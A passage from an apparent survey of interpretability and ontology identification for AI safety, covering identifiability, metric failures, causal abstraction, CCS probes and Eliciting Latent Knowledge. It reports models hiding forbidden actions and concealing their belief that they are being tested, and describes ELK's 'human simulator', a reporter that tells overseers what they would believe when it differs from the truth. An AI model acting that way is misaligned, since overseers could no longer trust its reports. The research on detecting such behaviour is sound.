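|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DMS-VAE, synthetic time series | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.77 |
| iVAE, same data | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.28 |
| CITRIS-VAE, images of 3D objects | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.44 |

With 10,000 labels, every iVAE variable is matched to the right concept but explains only 28 per cent of the variation in it. If the variable and the concept were both normally distributed, their signs would match in about 68 per cent of cases, a lower rate than in the rotation example. Finding the right variable is therefore much easier than getting one accurate enough to base a safety proof on.

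*SAFE-Dict*, a safety filter for robots by Wen, Yang and colleagues (2026), gets its concept labels from instructions that a language model writes, each containing one chosen concept, such as gasoline. The researchers run the robot's model on the instructions for each concept and take the main direction in which its activations vary as the direction for that concept. This direction has no natural sign, so the filter uses absolute values, which removes one of the remaining ambiguities. When the directions for dangerous concepts are too active, the filter weakens them, which cut the success rate of attacks by more than 70 per cent. Wen and colleagues argue that the directions are identifiable under standard assumptions about sparse data. The lower success rate is good evidence that the filter is useful, but it does not test those assumptions.

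### Metrics that give the wrong answer

To test whether a method has recovered the true variables, researchers usually run it on artificial data, where those variables are known, and compute a score between 0 and 1. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues examined the three most common scores and found that each fails in at least one common setting. They built the representations by hand instead of training them, so any failure came from the score.

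The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, pairs each learned variable with one true variable and averages the correlations. When the true variables are strongly correlated, any mixture of them correlates with all of them, and MCC rose as high as 0.97 for representations that mixed all of them. It also gave a perfect 1.0 to a representation that had kept only one variable out of ten, because it averages over only the matched pairs. For pure noise, it reached 0.83 when there were half as many learned variables as samples. The researchers consider MCC unreliable once the number of variables exceeds about a tenth of the number of samples. A layer of a Llama language model has 4,096 numbers, so a test on a few hundred sentences is far beyond that limit.

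R² measures how well a linear predictor reconstructs the true variables from the learned ones. It was the most robust of the three against false positives, and noise scored near zero. However, it does not distinguish a correct set of variables from a linear mixture of them. The 45-degree rotation would get a perfect score, even though its "person nearby" variable is off for a quarter of the people.

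The third score, DCI-D, measures whether each learned variable helps to predict only one true variable. It often fell to nearly zero for mixtures that had lost no information. When the representation had many more variables than the data, the score was too high instead, rising from about 0.42 to 0.80 for a mixed representation as the ratio grew from 1.5 to 10. Large language models usually have this surplus of variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues recommend reporting a random representation's score alongside any result, which would at least expose the inflated scores for noise.

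### Swapping parts of a computation

A variable can be identifiable and correctly named without affecting what the network does. Causal abstraction addresses this by testing whether a network implements a simpler algorithm, with the variable as one of its steps. The test changes the variable inside the network and checks whether the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

One standard task gives a network four items and asks whether the first pair matches in the same way as the second pair. A natural algorithm computes a, which is true if items 1 and 2 are equal, then b, which is true if items 3 and 4 are equal, and finally checks whether a = b. Researchers test it with an interchange intervention:

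1. Run the network on a base input such as red, red, blue, blue. Both pairs match, so the answer is "true".
2. Run it on a source input whose first pair differs, such as red, green, blue, blue.
3. Copy the part of a layer that supposedly stores a from the source run into the base run, and let the later layers finish.
4. Make the same swap in the algorithm. Now a is false and b is true, so the algorithm returns "false", and the network should too.

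The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the two outputs agree:

IIA = (swaps with matching outputs) / (all swaps)

Researchers use an abstraction alignment map φ to say which part of a layer stores a. The map turns the layer's activations h into new coordinates φ(h), and researchers assign some of these to a. They swap those coordinates and then apply the inverse map to return to ordinary activations. If φ leaves the activations unchanged, a corresponds to a set of individual neurons, whereas a rotation allows a to correspond to a direction such as u₁. Researchers usually train φ to make the swaps succeed, then measure the accuracy on swaps that were not in the training data.

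### Any algorithm fits if the map is flexible enough

The definition of causal abstraction does not require φ to be simple. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without some restriction the test is empty. Their theorem has five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as the set of all finite texts is.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
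- In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to lay out the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

For any algorithm that solves the task and any network that meets these conditions, there is a map φ under which every interchange intervention succeeds. The theorem covers interventions whose swapped-in values come from real inputs, as they do in practice.

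The assumptions make this result less surprising. If no two inputs share the same activations, the activations identify the input. A sufficiently flexible map can then look up the value that the algorithm's variable would have for that input and store it in the chosen coordinates. After a swap, the inverse map must produce activations that lead to the required output, and the third assumption guarantees that some exist. None of these steps depends on how the network solves the task. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

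The assumptions are mostly mild. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, have been proved to almost certainly give different inputs different activations before training, provided they compute with exact real numbers. The third assumption can fail for models with very large vocabularies, although this seems to be rare.

A theorem that a map exists does not show that anyone could find it, so Sutter and colleagues also tried to train such maps on a small three-layer network that solved the matching task almost perfectly. With linear maps, the accuracy of the swaps dropped sharply in the third layer, which earlier researchers had read as a sign of where the network stored the two comparisons. With non-linear maps, the drop disappeared. The most flexible map still achieved more than 80 per cent accuracy on an untrained network with random weights. The exception was an algorithm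 that copies the first item, on which every kind of map scored about 50 per cent. Further experiments suggested that the map was too small.

They then tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", where the answer is Juana. The algorithm has one internal variable, which records whether the two names appear in the same order the second time. Only the two larger models learned the task. Yet with non-linear maps, the swaps reached 100 per cent accuracy in randomly initialised models of every size. The swaps therefore made these models behave as if they were running an algorithm for a task they could not do.

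Other methods have the same problem. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) compare it to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Some of the salmon's brain regions seemed to respond to human emotions because the analysis had not corrected for the number of regions tested. Méloux and colleagues cite cases where several popular methods produced plausible explanations of random networks. One of these methods is the sparse autoencoder, which re-describes a layer as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at once. The paper recommends testing every explanation against explicit alternatives.

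### Restricting the map

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones. The choice of linear maps rests on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that networks store information in directions or flat subspaces of their activations. Linear maps cannot easily act as lookup tables, so the theorem no longer applies.

Sutter and colleagues' own results give this reply some support. In the 410-million-parameter model, a large non-linear map achieved nearly perfect accuracy throughout training. The linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task, as expected if it measured what the model had learned. But linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they too may learn part of the task. The researchers say they lean towards the linear hypothesis here but cannot give a formal reason.

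Sutter and colleagues also cite several studies as evidence that networks represent some concepts non-linearly, including one which found that language models add numbers using trigonometry. If the robot stored "person nearby" in such a form, a linear search could miss it, and the engineers might wrongly conclude that the network did not use it. The dilemma in the paper's title is that researchers may miss what the network is doing if they use only linear maps, but will find whatever they are looking for if they allow any map.

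No single family of functions suits claims about both concept erasure and causal abstraction. An erasure guarantee is stronger when it covers more powerful predictors, but a more powerful map weakens the evidence for a causal abstraction, because the map itself may be performing the computation attributed to the network.

An even stricter choice is to allow no transformation and treat individual neurons as the variables, which would remove the rotation ambiguity. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) summarises recent work supporting this choice by the company Goodfire, which found that removing the weakest 92 per cent of neuron activations in a type of language model increased its prediction error by only 2.9 per cent. This shows that few neurons matter at any one moment, but not that each one corresponds to a step in an algorithm. In Sutter and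 colleagues' matching task, individual neurons generally gave the worst results.

Testing the map on new kinds of input may be a better safeguard. When Sutter and colleagues trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with another, its accuracy was low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names. A map that still works for unfamiliar names, sentence structures and topics is harder to dismiss as a lookup table, even if it is non-linear. For a safety proof, though, engineers would have to know which new situations to include in the test.

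People also often conclude more from successful swaps than the results support. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues give the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If certain activations predict refusal, this shows only that they contain information about it. Changing them and causing refusal shows that they have an effect on the tested prompts, but not that they are the only mechanism for refusal or that the effect would persist under a new way of tricking the model.

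### Circuits with proofs

A circuit is a part of a network that supposedly accounts for some behaviour. Researchers usually test one by fixing the activations of everything outside it and checking, on a sample of inputs, that the output stays nearly the same. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, replace the sample with a proof. If f is the whole network and f_C is the circuit with everything else fixed, they prove that:

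for every z in Z, ‖f_C(z) − f(z)‖ ≤ δ

Here Z is a continuous region of inputs, such as all small changes to a set of images, and δ is the permitted difference. The check joins the network and a copy of the circuit into one larger network with a shared input, so that an ordinary verifier (α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification competition) can compare the two outputs. A second guarantee holds when the activations outside the circuit take any values that an input from Z could produce. In experiments on standard vision networks, circuits chosen by sampling stopped matching the network after even tiny changes to the input.

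Hadad and colleagues also prove that their circuits contain no unnecessary parts, in several senses of increasing strength. A toy example in the paper shows why this doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. Let x₁ and x₂ each be 0 or 1, and let ⊕ give 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 if they are the same. The network has six components, which compute x₂, x₁, x₁, x₁ ⊕ x₂, x₁ ⊕ x₂ and 0, and it combines their outputs with ⊕. The duplicates cancel and the 0 has no effect, so the network's output is always x₂.

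The first component alone is a perfect circuit for this network. The second and fourth together form another, because x₁ ⊕ (x₁ ⊕ x₂) = x₂. Both circuits match the network on every input, and neither would if any of its components were removed. The network has five such circuits, which describe two different ways of getting the answer, and nothing about the network makes the smallest circuit the true one.

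The proofs also take a lot of computation. To find a circuit from which no single component can be removed, the method may need a number of verification queries proportional to the square of the number of components. For 10,000 components, that could mean about 100 million queries. A faster version needs only a logarithmic number of queries, but it guarantees just that at least one of the circuit's components cannot be removed.

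*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) presents a way to test whether two networks work in the same way without having to name the algorithm they use. The method makes many variants of each network, changing only parts that do not matter to the behaviour, and checks whether the variants' representations distinguish the two networks. On a sentence-completion task with two names, pairs of models from the same family scored 0.73 on average in one family and 0.92 in the other, while pairs from different families scored 0.13. If the method is reliable, researchers could study a small model and apply what they learn to a larger one. However, its measure of similarity is linear, so it depends on much the same assumption as linear alignment maps.

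### What interpretability teams now aim for

The largest interpretability teams have scaled back the goal of explaining a whole network. Google DeepMind's team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025) that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving particular problems and measuring progress by experiment. Anthropic's team announced a similar change on 3 December 2026. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team used to focus on a long-term plan to understand networks fully by breaking them into interpretable components, but now gives priority to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

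One reason for the change is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people learn less from reading their outputs. Another is that models have carried out cyberattacks on real systems and tried to hide forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what was happening inside them at the time. Researchers have also found it difficult to get a full account of a model's mechanisms, while tools that translate activations into text have improved faster.

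*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one such tool. One language model turns an activation into a written description, and another is trained to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair for accurate reconstruction but does not directly reward true descriptions, so the identifiability problem arises here too. In principle, the two models could learn a code in which "the user is a doctor" means something else and still reconstruct the activation just as well.

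The descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so, and the researchers confirmed this with other methods. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (October 2026) improved a simpler Anthropic tool that uses a single linear map per layer to read out the concepts in a model's intermediate reasoning. This tool still relies on those concepts being roughly linear. Anthropic already uses tools that translate activations into text to monitor its models, but according to Lindsey they are not yet reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

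## How a model's concepts can differ from human concepts

Suppose the warehouse robot's engineers have identified an internal variable and shown that the network acts on it. The variable may still not mean "a person is nearby". People labelled the training images by looking at them, so the variable could track whether someone looking at the image would notice a person. The two concepts agree on almost every image, but they differ when the only sign of a worker is a shadow that most people overlook. The theorem by Fokkema and colleagues on how many labels are enough does not establish which concept the variable tracks, because it assumes that each human concept depends on exactly one learned variable.

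An ontology is the set of variables and categories an agent uses to describe the world. Ontology identification is the task of working out how a model's ontology corresponds to human concepts.

### Goals written in an outdated ontology

One version of the problem, called an ontological crisis, arises when an agent replaces the ontology in which its goal is defined. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) considers an agent whose goal is a utility function, which gives every state in the agent's ontology a number for how desirable it is. For example, programmers might give an agent that describes the world in classical physics the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature, and define temperature through the movement of atoms. If the agent switches to quantum physics, its new ontology may not contain atoms, and the definition would no longer refer to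 anything.

Programmers could avoid such crises by defining the goal through sensor readings, which stay the same when the ontology changes. But a reading is only a proxy for the state of the room, and the agent could get good readings by manipulating the thermometer. The paper therefore tries to translate the goal. Let O₀ be the old ontology, O₁ the new one and U the utility function on O₀. A map φ gives, for each new state s, the probability φ(t | s) that it corresponds to the old state t. The translated utility is the average:

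U₁(s) = sum over t in O₀ of φ(t | s) × U(t)

De Blanc chooses φ by looking for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each ontology simulate the other. With a good pair, the agent can translate a new state into the old ontology, predict the effect of an action there and translate the result back. The result should nearly match a prediction made directly in the new ontology. Both ontologies should also predict nearly the same sensor readings.

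In the paper's example, an agent believes it is in a four-cell corridor, and its goal is to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers the corridor has five cells. The best of ten computer searches matched the new ends to the old ends, the new second cell to the old second, and the new fourth to the old third. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the old second and third. The translated utility is 1 at the right-hand end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

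Other goals translate less cleanly. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second cell from the left, the same map would give the new second cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell a utility of 0.503. The agent would treat the middle cell as half a success, though nobody had decided it should. The method also needs both ontologies written out as tables of probabilities, which nobody has for a neural network or a person. The method's author calls it ad hoc and impractical for large ontologies.

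### Values that depend on things nobody observes

An agent that changes its own ontology at least starts with the old one. An AI system that serves people has to work with an ontology that exists only in their heads. The alignment researcher John Wentworth analysed this case in *The Pointers Problem* (2020). He models a person as an ideal decision-maker who picks the action a with the highest expected utility:

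E[u(X) | a]

Here X stands for all the variables in the person's model of the world. A few are sense data, such as the light that reaches the eye. Most are latent variables that the person infers, such as trees, cars and other people's happiness. People mostly care about these latent variables, and about their true values rather than their own estimates of them. For example, someone may want a friend who went missing ten years ago to be living happily, even though they will never find out whether the friend is.

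The pointers problem is to say which variables in the world, or in another agent's model, correspond to the latent variables in a person's model, and what "correspond" means. Some of these latent variables correspond to nothing. For example, a person might value the happiness of ghosts, but no fact about the world settles whether ghosts are happy. An AI system that adopts the person's model will share its errors and predict badly, while a system with a more accurate model may have no variable for what the person values.

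Asking people for their preferences does not avoid the problem. Suppose a system shows people pictures from several possible worlds and asks for a ranking. They rank a world low if the pictures include mass graves, but they don't notice the killings in a world where no photographer recorded them. The system could learn that people want mass killings to stay out of the news. If it asks people to rank its actions instead, they have to predict the consequences, which they may not be able to do. Observing people's behavior doesn't solve the problem either, because their choices don't show how much they value the happiness of strangers they cannot affect.

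Wentworth leaves open the possibility of translating between a model's concepts and human ones. The concept "tree" refers to a pattern found all over the Earth, and examining one tree gives information about others. Even an alien with a very different model of the world could discover this pattern, because it is useful for prediction. The theorems on natural latents are meant to establish when two agents must share such a pattern.

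Abram Demski, whose earlier posts gave the problem its name, replied that a general rule for matching two models could not fully solve it. If an AI system believes that the moon is made of blue cheese and its user doesn't, the system will make plans that the user has no reason to trust, even if it has the user's exact utility function. People already revise their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist. Demski argues that the system should learn how people, on reflection, would want to revise their values in such cases.

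### The guarded diamond

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), restates the problem as one about training. ARC describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

In their example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system uses a predictor, a network that takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the video the camera will record next. The system searches through many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video people would rate highly. Some sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, and one of them might replace the diamond with a fake or interfere with the camera while its video still looks perfect.

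To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to account for the interference somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues call this information the model's latent knowledge and aim to extract it. They consider adding a second output, the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can train the reporter only on scenarios simple enough for them to be sure of the answer.

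To show how this could fail, the report assumes that both the predictor and the people reason with Bayesian networks, which are sets of variables with probabilities for how each depends on the others. The human network has a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for every point in space, recording what is there. Training could then produce either of these reporters:

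- The direct translator converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It checks which points contain the diamond, works out whether they lie inside the vault and answers accordingly.
- The human simulator takes only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person would believe after seeing them and gives that as the answer.

Let s be the state of the world that the predictor infers, v the predicted video, and a the actions. Let c(s) be the correct translation of s into human variables, and H(v, a) what a person would infer from the video and the actions. For a question q, the direct translator outputs Answer(q, c(s)) and the human simulator outputs Answer(q, H(v, a)). The table shows both outputs when q is whether the diamond is still there.

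| Scenario | In the training data | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe, camera working | yes | yes | yes |
| Theft in full view | yes | no | no |
| Theft with clumsy interference that people notice | yes | no | no |
| Theft with interference that people cannot detect | no | no | yes |

In every training scenario people infer the truth, so the reporters give identical answers and have the same loss. Testing them on fresh scenarios of the same kind doesn't distinguish them either. If a reporter answered 10,000 such scenarios without an error, we could be 95 per cent confident that its error rate on them is below about 3 in 10,000, but this would be equally true of both reporters. Errors in the labels favour the human simulator. If people label 1 per cent of the scenarios wrongly, a perfect human simulator reproduces their mistakes and matches every label,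 while a perfect direct translator matches only 99 per cent.

### Attempts to tell the reporters apart

Better labels would only partly solve this problem. To produce them, a human operator could run the vault, try to fool other people and then label what really happened. Suppose the camera has 100 weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator exploits number 9, and an observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 misses the theft. A reporter that imitates the observer gets the answer wrong in training. A reporter that checks all 100 gets it right, but it would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody knows.

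AI assistants could teach people more physics so that people can label a wider range of attacks. Christiano and colleagues doubt that this teaching would keep up with what a network learns, because training may discover some facts with far less computation than any assistant would need to explain them. People could instead adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, without having to discover it themselves. However, the best model might contain no variable for "diamond", in which case people could use it to label only the video.

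Designers could also add a penalty during training that depends on how the reporter computes its answers. The report examines several penalties and finds a way in which each could fail:

- Complexity. The human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while the direct translator only needs a definition of each concept. But the definitions get longer as the predictor's ontology moves further from the human one. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to work up from fields to atoms, molecules and solid objects.
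- Computing time. The direct translator can reuse conclusions that the predictor has already reached. It loses this advantage if the training questions are easy to answer by human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues think that a cleverly designed dataset might still make this penalty work.
- Reliance on late variables. The predictor computes the video last, so a penalty on using late results should count against the human simulator. But what people will believe can become clear before the truth does. If a robber has hacked the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can find out, people will believe that it is safe whether or not the theft happens.
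- Inconsistency. In two nearly identical scenarios, the same interference may be visible in one and hidden in the other. A human simulator reports it only in the first, which would look suspicious. A more elaborate reporter could learn to keep its false answers consistent.

These are worst-case arguments. Christiano and colleagues reject a training method if they can describe any plausible predictor for which it fails, however unlikely. They do not show that training would produce a human simulator. They find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy questions would also answer hard ones honestly. They were also unsure whether ontology identification made up 5 or 50 per cent of what remained to be solved.

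The warehouse engineers are better off than the owners of the vault because they can give every worker a radio tag and label the images by the tags' positions. An image that shows only a worker's shadow then gets the label "person", which separates "a person is nearby" from "someone would notice a person". But the labels now also fit "a tag is nearby", which differs from the intended concept whenever a visitor comes in without a tag. The engineers can deal with that by letting people without tags walk around during the recordings. Each such step requires them to think of the alternative concept and to find out the truth independently. The report is about systems so capable that people could not do either.

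### A consistency condition that any feature can meet

If human labels are the source of the trouble, researchers could try to find a model's knowledge without them. Collin Burns and colleagues proposed a way to do this in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022). Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". A probe, which is a small classifier trained on the model's activations, gives each text a probability of being true. If these probabilities are p⁺ and p⁻, training minimises the following loss, averaged over all questions:

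[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the probabilities of a statement and its negation add up to 1. The second term penalizes assigning both a probability of one half. Burns and colleagues argued that truth satisfies such consistency conditions and that few other features in a language model are likely to satisfy them.

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the loss without tracking truth. Suppose h is any rule that assigns 0 or 1 to each question, such as whether the question contains an even number of letters, and the probe outputs p⁺ = h and p⁻ = 1 − h. The first term is then [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = 0. The second term is also zero, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, and its answers are the values of h.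 For 20 questions there are 2²⁰, or about a million, such rules, and each gives zero loss.

A second theorem covers probes whose outputs lie between 0 and 1. It shows that any probe can be converted into one that has the same loss but gives any chosen set of answers. Wherever the original probe's answer differs from the chosen one, the conversion replaces both probabilities with 1 minus their value. For example, p⁺ = 0.9 and p⁻ = 0.2 become 0.1 and 0.8. The first term of the loss stays at 0.01, because (0.9 − 0.8)² = (0.1 − 0.2)². The second term would change under the original formula, so the theorem uses a corrected version that treats high and low probabilities symmetrically, which keeps this term the same too.

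Like the theorem of Sutter and colleagues on causal abstraction, these results show that misleading solutions exist, but not that training finds them. For example, CCS uses a linear probe, which may be unable to compute whether a question has an even number of letters. The theorems do show that a low loss is not by itself evidence of knowledge. If CCS finds knowledge, it is because of the model, the prompt or the training procedure.

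Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested what the method finds in practice. They had Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, classify film reviews as positive or negative, and trained CCS probes from 50 random starting points. With ordinary prompts, the probes usually identified the sentiment. When the researchers added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt, accuracy on the sentiment fell to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. Many of the probes instead identified the added word with 100 per cent accuracy. Principal component analysis and k-means clustering, two standard methods that do not use consistency, also mostly picked up the random word.

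Real data rarely contain such an obvious distraction, so another experiment inserted a randomly chosen positive or negative opinion of the review from a character called Alice. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. This resembles the human simulator, since the probes tracked what someone believes rather than what is true. But the researchers point out a simpler explanation, which is that the probes may only have detected whether the word in Alice's opinion matched the word at the end of the prompt.

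A further test ruled out that explanation by never stating Alice's opinion on the text in question. The prompt gave examples in which Alice identified the topics of texts correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for new texts about companies but remained accurate on other topics. The two standard methods were mostly unaffected. So the result depends on the method and even on the random starting point, and researchers can't tell from the loss which probes to trust.

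Burns has suggested that only a few features in a model would behave like truth, so researchers could list them all and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because a model that predicts text from the internet benefits from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, and each set of beliefs would be about as consistent as the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods that add more consistency conditions to have the same problem. In their experiments, probes trained on correct labels worked well, but no such labels exist for questions that people cannot answer. The newer tools that translate activations into text do not use a consistency condition, but their training does not directly reward true descriptions either.

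### Whether an alien ontology would contain human concepts

How much this matters depends on how far the concepts of advanced AI systems will be from human ones. Wentworth's *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024) explains why he disagrees with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who expects advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Wentworth traces most of the disagreement to the natural abstraction hypothesis, the claim that AI systems will arrive at largely the same high-level concepts as people. He expects the hypothesis to hold but puts the chance that Yudkowsky is right to doubt it at 10 to 20 per cent. If it fails badly, he would consider a 99 per cent chance of doom reasonable. In that case, people could not reliably give an AI system instructions or values, because its concepts would include no faithful equivalent for the words. Interpretability would offer only rough correlations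 that break down in new situations.

He illustrates the failure with an AI system that models the whole world directly as quantum fields. The system simulates every particle in people and can predict what they will say, but none of its reasoning uses concepts such as "person" or "company". Someone would have to specify any goal for it in terms of quantum fields.

Ozzie Gooen objected that such a system could easily work out what people mean. If asked whether something counts as "the company", it could correctly predict what a person would say. Wentworth, who said he was playing devil's advocate, replied that even then the system would have no reason to use human concepts. A student can pass an exam by predicting which answers the examiner will mark as correct, and the system could do the same by simulating the examiner's body. This is in effect the human simulator again, which gives the right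 answer whenever the examiner would but is unreliable in cases where the examiner would be fooled.

Another commenter, dxu, argued that the danger arises when there is no person to simulate. If the goal is to run a company in a way that people would accept after long deliberation, and nobody actually deliberates, the system has to rely on some internal stand-in for their approval. This stand-in matched human approval during training, but it may be a strange function of quantum fields that doesn't match anything human in other situations. Ebenezer Dukakis replied that this is the familiar problem of generalising to new conditions, and that a system that predicts a philosopher's book from quantum fields has had a lot of practice at reading the philosopher's opinions from those fields. They disagree about which of many equally accurate solutions training would favour, and Farquhar and colleagues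 found with CCS that small details can decide this.

Yudkowsky's reply was less extreme than the position Wentworth had attributed to him. In 2022 he had described the thoughts of AI systems as "utterly alien on a staggering scale". In his reply, he wrote that he would not be surprised to find distinct thoughts about electrons in an AI system. He expects an AI system's concepts to differ more from human ones when they concern possible actions, and most of all when they depend on the mind that uses them. "Easy to understand" is an example, since it depends on who is trying to understand. He places human values and corrigibility (an AI system's willingness to let people correct it) in this group.

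On this view, the warehouse robot is a fairly favourable case, because "a person is within two metres" describes the physical world and a wide range of models might represent it. "A person would object to this" depends on human minds, so a proof about a variable with that label would need much stronger evidence that the label is right. Lucius Bushnaq, another commenter, thinks AI systems will represent even human values fairly explicitly, because people pursue goals and the easiest way to predict them is to keep track of those goals. He adds that a system can represent human values in order to predict people without sharing those values.

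Yudkowsky raised another concern, which he suspects accounts for more of the disagreement. Even if human concepts have a reasonably short translation into a system's ontology, current training methods may not be able to make the system pursue the translated goal. Wentworth agrees that ordinary training probably can't. He hopes researchers will find another way, such as locating the part of a system that searches for plans and giving it a different target.

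### Understandable concepts and familiar ones

A weaker hope is that people could learn a network's concepts even if they do not already share them. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call this the Principle of Explanatory Optimism, the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms with which neural networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed unless the conjecture is true.

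Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the fact that the world contains regularities. For example, a pendulum's position over time follows from a short equation and its starting point. Training data inherit such regularities, and a network can handle new cases only to the extent that it has captured them. The network's internal calculations therefore contain an explanation of its behaviour that researchers can try to extract. People learn from the same world, which gives some reason to expect that they and networks share some concepts. But the two may capture different regularities, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi note that networks often rely on concepts that are not obvious to people. They offer the principle as a conjecture and do not measure how often it holds.

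An explanation of a network is behaviourally faithful if it produces the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the activations in the network's layers. The difference matters because the direct translator and the human simulator give the same outputs on all the training data but calculate them differently.

An understandable concept is useful for a safety proof even when it is the wrong one. Suppose the engineers find that their robot's variable for detecting people actually represents "an upright object taller than one metre that has moved in the last ten seconds". No human safety rule uses this concept, but the engineers can see that the variable will miss someone kneeling to tie a shoelace. They can then retrain the network or add a sensor. If they know only that the variable agreed with their labels on every test image, they can't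 predict which people it will miss.

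## When one agent's concepts can be translated into another's

The warehouse engineers can correct a variable such as "an upright object that has moved in the last ten seconds" only after they have found it in the network and worked out what it means. They would have less to do if they knew from a theorem which human concepts they could compute from any model that predicts well enough. Researchers have proved results of this kind in two theories. The theory of natural latents concerns variables that explain everything two observations have in common and that an observer can work out from either observation alone. Condensation deals with many overlapping concepts at once.

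### The conditions for translation

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who each have a probabilistic model of the same environment. Both models cover two observations, X₁ and X₂, such as the footage from two cameras in opposite corners of a warehouse. Alice explains the footage with a latent variable A, and Bob explains it with a latent variable B. The paper makes two assumptions about them:

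- Agreement on observables. Alice and Bob give the same probability to every combination of X₁ and X₂.
- Mediation. Each agent's latent explains all of the interaction between the two observations. Once one knows B, for example, X₁ gives no further information about X₂, so P(X₁, X₂ | B) = P(X₁ | B) × P(X₂ | B).

The models may otherwise have nothing in common. Alice wants to be sure that A is a function of B whatever latent Bob uses, so that anyone who knew the value of B could work out the value of A. The main theorem shows that she can be sure of this if and only if her latent also satisfies a condition called redundancy:

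A = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂)

Redundancy means that either observation alone is enough to work out A. A natural latent is a latent variable that satisfies both mediation and redundancy. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium is an approximate example. Any sizeable chunk of the gas is enough to work out the temperature, and once one knows it, the movements of the molecules in one chunk give almost no information about those in a distant chunk.

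The proof that redundancy is enough starts with Alice's model, which gives probability 1 to f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂). Bob's model does too, because the two agree on the observations. By mediation, X₁ and X₂ are independent given any value of B, so f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are too. If A could still take two values given some value of B, with nonzero probabilities p and q, then f₁ would give the first value while f₂ gave the second with probability p × q, which is more than zero. This contradicts the fact that f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂) are equal with probability 1, so A can take only one value for each value of B, which makes it a function of B.

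This half of the proof does not use the mediation condition on Alice's latent. That condition matters when Bob's latent is also natural, because each latent is then a function of the other and both carry the same information.

No weaker condition guarantees translation. Bob may use any latent that mediates between X₁ and X₂. X₁ itself qualifies, because X₂ adds no information about X₁ once X₁ is known, and X₂ qualifies for the same reason. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of X₁ alone, in case Bob uses B = X₁, and also a function of X₂ alone, in case he uses B = X₂. Together, these two requirements are the redundancy condition.

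The same choice shows how little "translation" can mean here. Suppose Bob is a network whose only latent is the raw footage from the first camera. If that footage always reveals whether a person is nearby, Alice's "person nearby" is a function of Bob's latent, as the theorem requires. But that function is a complete person detector, which the engineers would still have to build. Like Sutter and colleagues' theorem on alignment maps, this theorem shows only that a function exists. Bob's model need not have a separate variable for people. Wentworth's imagined system of quantum fields could also satisfy the theorem.

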